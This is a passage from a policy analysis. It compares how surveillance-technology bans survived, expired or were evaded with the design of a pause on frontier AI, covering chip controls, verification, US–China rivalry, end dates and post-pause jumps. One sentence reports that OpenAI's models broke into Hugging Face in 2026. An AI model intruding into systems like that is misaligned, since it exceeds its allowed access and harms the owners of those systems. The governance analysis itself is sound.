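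Outsiders can monitor surveillance programs only when they can get information about them. People without a security clearance could not track what remained of Total Information Awareness after it moved into the intelligence budget. Mission Local (2026) reported that San Francisco's supervisors voted 7–4 in July 2026 to audit the city's use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The change was part of a 362-page ordinance that removed or reduced many reporting requirements. After objections, the board restored some of them, including reports on sexual harassment and domestic violence, but left the surveillance audit at five years.

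### Repeal, expiry, exceptions and evasion

Repealing a restriction is more visible than letting it expire. Lawmakers in New Orleans and Virginia had to propose a replacement and vote for it in public, which gave opponents time to organise. California's law expired without a majority ever voting to end it.

Exceptions can make a restriction ineffective from the start. The clause for secret intelligence work let some of the research from Total Information Awareness continue, and the EU's exceptions allow live scanning in any country whose parliament accepts them. ARTICLE 19 found that Berkeley's ban requires officials to destroy any facial recognition results they receive by accident, but lets them use such results in a criminal investigation, when police would most want them. Italy's 2021 moratorium exempted judges and prosecutors and let police apply for approval case by case.

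Lawmakers can also add exceptions later. Vermont exempted software used in child sexual exploitation cases a few months after its ban, according to the trade magazine SDM. The exemption seems like a partial failure, but refusing such a narrow request might have led to a campaign to repeal the whole ban.

A ban can remain law while police evade it or turn to substitutes. In six of the 17 cities whose bans The Markup examined, officials said that police could still get facial recognition results from outside sources. Easthampton, Massachusetts, would accept results from other police agencies but not from businesses, while the police chief in nearby Northampton would accept both. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Northampton's ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, so its police may not use it at all.

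EFF's advice to cover information as well as software closes most of this gap on paper, but officers in San Francisco and Austin still asked other forces for searches. Suppliers can also limit access. Clearview told its customers in 2023 that it would restrict a feature for exporting results, partly because sharing could hurt its business. MacMillan found that an officer in Leander apparently kept pasting images into emails to Austin's police.

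Counting the bans in force misses most of these problems. Bans that are repealed or expire drop out of the count, but a ban that is full of exceptions, or that police ignore, counts the same as one that works.

### Symbolic bans and legitimising conditions

At least some bans appear to have changed practice. Prague's airport switched off its cameras once the EU's rule applied, and the known violations of San Francisco's ban amount to a few searches in several years. Some critics think bans are mostly symbolic, and Pittsburgh's was. Ricky Burgess, a councillor there, called it "window dressing" and voted for it under protest because it did not cover software that other police departments shared. Industry also treated broad bans as a real threat. Amazon first lobbied Portland, Oregon, when the city proposed to restrict private businesses as well as the police, and spent $12,000 on the effort,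 according to The Markup.

Other critics object to allowing a technology under conditions. ARTICLE 19 argues that permissive rules can encourage the technology and make it look legitimate. Britain is the clearest example. After losing in court, the police there wrote a better policy and then put cameras in more places with the court's approval.

San Francisco used both approaches in one ordinance, which banned facial recognition and allowed plate readers subject to approval. The police later shared plate data with federal agencies, apparently in breach of a state law, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In September 2026 the city kept its Flock cameras and tightened the rules (KQED, *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*, 2026). Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid criticised the decision for EFF in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak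 Safeguards* (2026). Sturm pointed out in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (2026) that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches.

Both rules applied in the same city, with the same politics and watchdogs, and the ban on facial recognition did better than the conditions on plate readers. But in 2019 the police were already using plate readers and had no facial recognition to give up, so existing use may explain the difference as much as the type of rule does. Conditions can also be strict, as they are in Detroit's settlement. New Orleans had strict rules on paper too, and officers got around them through Project NOLA, but that was a failure of enforcement, which could have happened under a ban as well.

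ARTICLE 19 still recommends moratoriums in some places, because demanding a full ban can be "the end of the conversation" with a government. For campaigners who follow this advice, New York's moratorium, which required a study and a decision, is a better model than California's.

### What seven cases can establish

Seven explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and the twelve decisions cover at most twelve of them. No statistical method could reliably separate the explanations from so few combinations. Detroit and New Orleans, for example, both had high murder rates and police who relied on the software, so comparing them can't show which factor mattered more.

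Even a small set of cases can disprove a strong claim, because one counterexample is enough. San Francisco shows that a ban can last without a coalition across party lines, and New Orleans shows that having no end date is not enough to make a ban last. The default is the best-supported explanation, mainly because of the failed vote in California, which is one vote in one state. Any ranking of the other six would be a guess.

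Nearly all the city bans on facial recognition have survived, so San Francisco's may have lasted, like the others, because few people tried hard to end it. A better study would follow every local ban, along with the cities that considered one and refused, and record crime, existing use of the technology and the wording of each law. But so few bans have been repealed that even this study would reveal more about how cities come to adopt them than about why they abandon them.

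## How far the surveillance lessons apply to an AI pause

The surveillance campaigns dealt mostly with police forces, schools and city councils. An AI pause would have to restrain very rich companies and the governments that want them to win. Only some of the lessons depend on that difference.

### Stopping a few developers

San Francisco's supervisors could ban facial recognition because they controlled the police department's rules and budget. No council or parliament has that kind of control over AI developers, which raise their money from investors and could train models abroad. Total Information Awareness is also a weak precedent, since Congress was paying for the research and could end it by cutting the funding.

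Supporters of a pause can reply that very few organisations can train a frontier model. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) explains that this is because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a handful can run the finished model. Governments could therefore require owners to keep large clusters of chips in monitored data centres, and prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. A developer shut out of those data centres would have few other places to train a model, whereas police who lost one supplier of face searches could turn to several others.

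This control weakens with time. Smugglers move chips, and researchers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Training methods also improve, so the same ability needs less computation each year. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, a run that needs N chips today will need

N / gᵗ

chips after t years. The estimates Barnett cites for g range from 3 to 60. At 3, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. At 60, it would take 28 chips in two years. These figures assume that researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, and Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

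*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also calls for limits on research. It cites American arms export rules, which held back private use of encryption until 1996. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report on four earlier technologies, treats the same episode as a warning. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost business to foreign ones. Products with deliberately weakened encryption left security holes that people were still finding in 2023. Free speech law also made it doubtful that the government could stop people from sharing encryption methods.

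Vermeer finds more broadly that governments control physical things far better than knowledge. A short AI pause could rely mostly on controlling chips, but a long one would need limits on ideas, which no surveillance campaign had to ask for.

### What inspectors could see

A training run leaves fewer public records than a camera contract, but police in New Orleans and New Bedford also kept quiet about their surveillance tools, and large data centres are hard to hide. Barnett suggests that inspectors could find them using satellite images, power supplies and chip sales records.

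It is much harder to know what the chips inside a data center are doing, because companies train new models and run existing ones on the same kind of machine. Devices that could tell the two apart are still at an early stage, and they would also have to withstand a government trying to fool them. If nobody trusted the devices, states could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but then people would lose existing models too. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but missiles are easier to count than computations.

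San Diego can take its cameras down, but nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A restriction therefore has to come before the dangerous model exists. The surveillance cases also suggest acting before anyone depends on a tool. Acting early matters more with AI, but it is also harder, because lawmakers would be giving up something they had never seen work.

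*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of risky innovation, describes a trade-off between two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by developing it, which may do irreversible damage, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later. But the paper judges the 2023 call for a six-month pause on AI development premature, because the more powerful models that followed had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

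The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hindsight is also a poor test of a precaution, since a driver who gets home safely without a seat belt has not shown that seat belts are useless. The point about learning is stronger and resembles Nora Belrose's objection that safety researchers need advanced models to study.

### What a rival would gain

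A city without plate readers may solve fewer car thefts, but the cameras in the next town do not threaten it. Governments do see other countries' AI as a threat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely if they slow down, and wants a law requiring testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors.

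This worry has some basis. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the Americans would restart about five months behind.

Supporters of a pause draw the opposite conclusion from the same small lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is that long, so the United States needs an agreement with China anyway. Lifland would halt AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the race allowed.

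Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company. It would stop developing more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. This partly answers the objection to stopping alone that the blogger Scott Alexander had recently made, though Alexander still supports a global pause (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). But the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such evidence.

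When American executives called for a slowdown in September, China described the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier work, covers the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One lesson researchers draw from the plan's failure is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Still, the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

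Rivalry between countries does not always lead them to build or keep powerful weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. Sweden had the ability to build a bomb by the late 1950s and formally gave up the programme in 1968. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal and had given it up by 1995. Protesters there had already forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, though much of the later disarmament relied on American money and technical help.

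These successes are hard to apply to AI because companies earn revenue from each better model, whereas a bomb in a silo earns nothing. Many other abandoned projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, were expensive or impractical, so it is hard to tell whether restraint or loss of interest ended them. Historians may also overlook decisions not to build weapons, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces.

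### Harms that lie ahead

Opponents of facial recognition could name people whom the police had wrongly arrested, while opponents of frontier AI mainly fear a disaster that has not happened, though they can also cite the incidents of 2026. This handicap may matter less than it seems, since surveillance campaigners won some restrictions without a named victim.

Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops also gained support, although nobody could point to a disaster the crops had caused. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved the crops, were in the news in those years and probably made people more suspicious of tampering with food and animals. Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients, several governments banned crops that the EU had approved,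 and the EU stopped approving new ones for several years. By 2018, farmers in Europe grew genetically modified crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

European shoppers gave up very little, however, because the crops made food only slightly cheaper. Their governments also didn't feel less safe when American farmers grew the crops. An AI pause that left existing models in use would also require little sacrifice from consumers, but it would require a large one from governments that think they are in a race.

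Vermeer's comparison of two pauses in genetics shows what else a moratorium may need. After scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, some feared creating microbes that caused cancer. Scientists agreed to halt the riskiest experiments, and laboratories everywhere complied. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for restarting. From 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing the DNA of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. When researchers then proposed a global moratorium, many leading colleagues opposed it.

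Vermeer's explanation is that the scientists of the 1970s were a small community who agreed on a narrow technical danger, whereas the later dispute involved ethics, more commercial interests and many more people. Vermeer concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, but that a serious incident might change this. Such incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, and some rival chief executives now agree that AI is moving too fast. They do not agree that anyone should stop, so Vermeer's condition is only partly met.

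### Ending on a date or on a finding

The lesson about defaults carries over best, because it concerns how legislatures behave, not what they regulate. Suppose Congress bans training runs above a set amount of computation from 1 July 2028. In one version of the law, the ban ends after a year. In the other, it stays in force until a regulator lifts it, which the regulator can do after a year if it finds that developers have passed safety tests listed in the law. The president elected in November 2028 would take office the following January, during the ban's first year.

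| What happens | Pause that ends on 1 July 2029 | Pause that ends on a regulator's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | Training resumes, whatever the safety tests show | The pause continues, possibly for years |
| The new president opposes the pause | The president waits about five months and vetoes any extension | The president appoints a regulator who lifts the pause |
| An AI system causes a disaster in May 2029 | Congress has weeks to pass an extension | The regulator withholds the finding |
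| A Chinese model overtakes American ones in May 2029 | Opponents can wait for the date | Opponents press for repeal or an exception |

The first row repeats what happened in California and New York. Supporters of a pause would prefer New York's result, but companies could fairly complain that a regulator that has no staff or doesn't want to decide could make a one-year pause last ten years.

A change of government could end both versions on the same day. A duty to publish the evidence, a right to challenge the finding in court and overlapping terms for a board of regulators would each slow the president down. None of these would help if the new administration did not enforce the law.

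After a disaster, a pause that lasts until a required finding is made works better because it continues without a vote, although public anger might also push Congress to extend a pause with an end date. If a rival pulls ahead, an end date works better because repeal is hardly worth fighting for when the pause has only weeks left. Without an end date, companies and the armed forces would demand a national security exception, like the one that let some of the research from Total Information Awareness continue.

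A better law would combine the two designs. It could keep the pause in force until the regulator ruled, but give the regulator 90 days to rule and let developers sue if it missed the deadline. The regulator could not then end the pause by failing to act, and could not easily prolong it that way.

Sceptics may still prefer a fixed date because it is easy to verify, while Lifland expects disputes over whether a model is safe to be unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. Letting the companies make that judgement would not solve the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police its own slowdown and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

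Another fear is that a pause would never end. *The Problem With the EU’s Moratorium on Face Recognition*, a letter from early 2020, objected to a plan for a pause of three to five years because "Five years is an eternity in AI". In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks AI is very unlikely to stay switched off for an extremely long time, because people do not forget about something so valuable. Her argument is convincing for humanity in the long run, but it is less reassuring for a patient who needs a treatment within five years.

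A treaty raises the same choice on a larger scale. Finke compares conditions for relaxing a limit on training, assuming NATO's members and China have signed. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Developers who expected it to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to restart. A condition based on safety progress would be more accurate but harder to verify, and governments would dislike handing the judgement to outside experts.

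None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey lists criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most only set out how a country can leave. Finke therefore recommends limiting a pause treaty to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

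As worded, this plan has California's weakness, because the treaty would lapse unless the signatories reached an agreement. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of them decide if full agreement looks unlikely. Keeping the limit in force while they argued would be safer, but fewer governments might sign. A treaty without an end date can also fail. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

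### Does a pause store up a jump?

Barnett's figures give some support to Belrose's warning that companies could leap ahead when a pause ended. Even at the lowest rate Barnett cites, a year of improvements in methods would let the same chips do the work of three times as many.

There are few clear historical examples of such a jump after a standstill. The closest is the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once car builders could get them, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to where the pre-war trend would have put it, and then stalled again. Optical fibres also improved in a burst after a standstill, but they had stalled for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three advances at once.

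Other industries that governments restrained did not rebound. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that brewers returned with much cheaper methods, though good price data are missing. The cost of building American nuclear power plants fell in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules tightened. Even people who want looser rules hope at most to return to the old costs, not to reach the far lower ones that the 1960s trend would have produced by now.

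There are several likely reasons. Governments rarely lift a restriction completely. In DNA research, for example, strict rules replaced the halt. Investors and skilled staff move to other fields. A restriction can also slow progress in the technologies that the restricted one depends on. Makers of jet engines never depended on racing cars as a market, but AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a pause would give chip companies less reason to improve them.

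Another critic, wolajacy (2026), argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a LessWrong forum post, that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" rather than a jump. The critic considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Few people would accept that ranking, but the economic argument is plausible. A pause could cause a jump or a long slump, but is unlikely to cause both at once.

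The design of the pause would affect which outcome was more likely. If a pause stopped only training, companies would keep selling their existing models and buying chips, and if it had a fixed end date, investors would know when to expect the next model. Such a pause would resemble the land speed record more than Prohibition, so a one-year pause with a fixed end is probably the most likely to produce a jump. An open-ended pause would discourage investment more. The reassuring examples also come partly from restrictions that never fully ended, whereas California's restriction ended overnight.

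A regulator could soften a jump by raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, and testing the new models at each step before allowing the next. This would work only if the limit covered what drives progress. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. The estimate comes from a model with very uncertain inputs, and from people who want a longer pause, but the reasoning is sound. Halting research as well would delay dangerous capabilities for longer and leave less unreleased progress, but it would require the kind of control over knowledge that failed with encryption.
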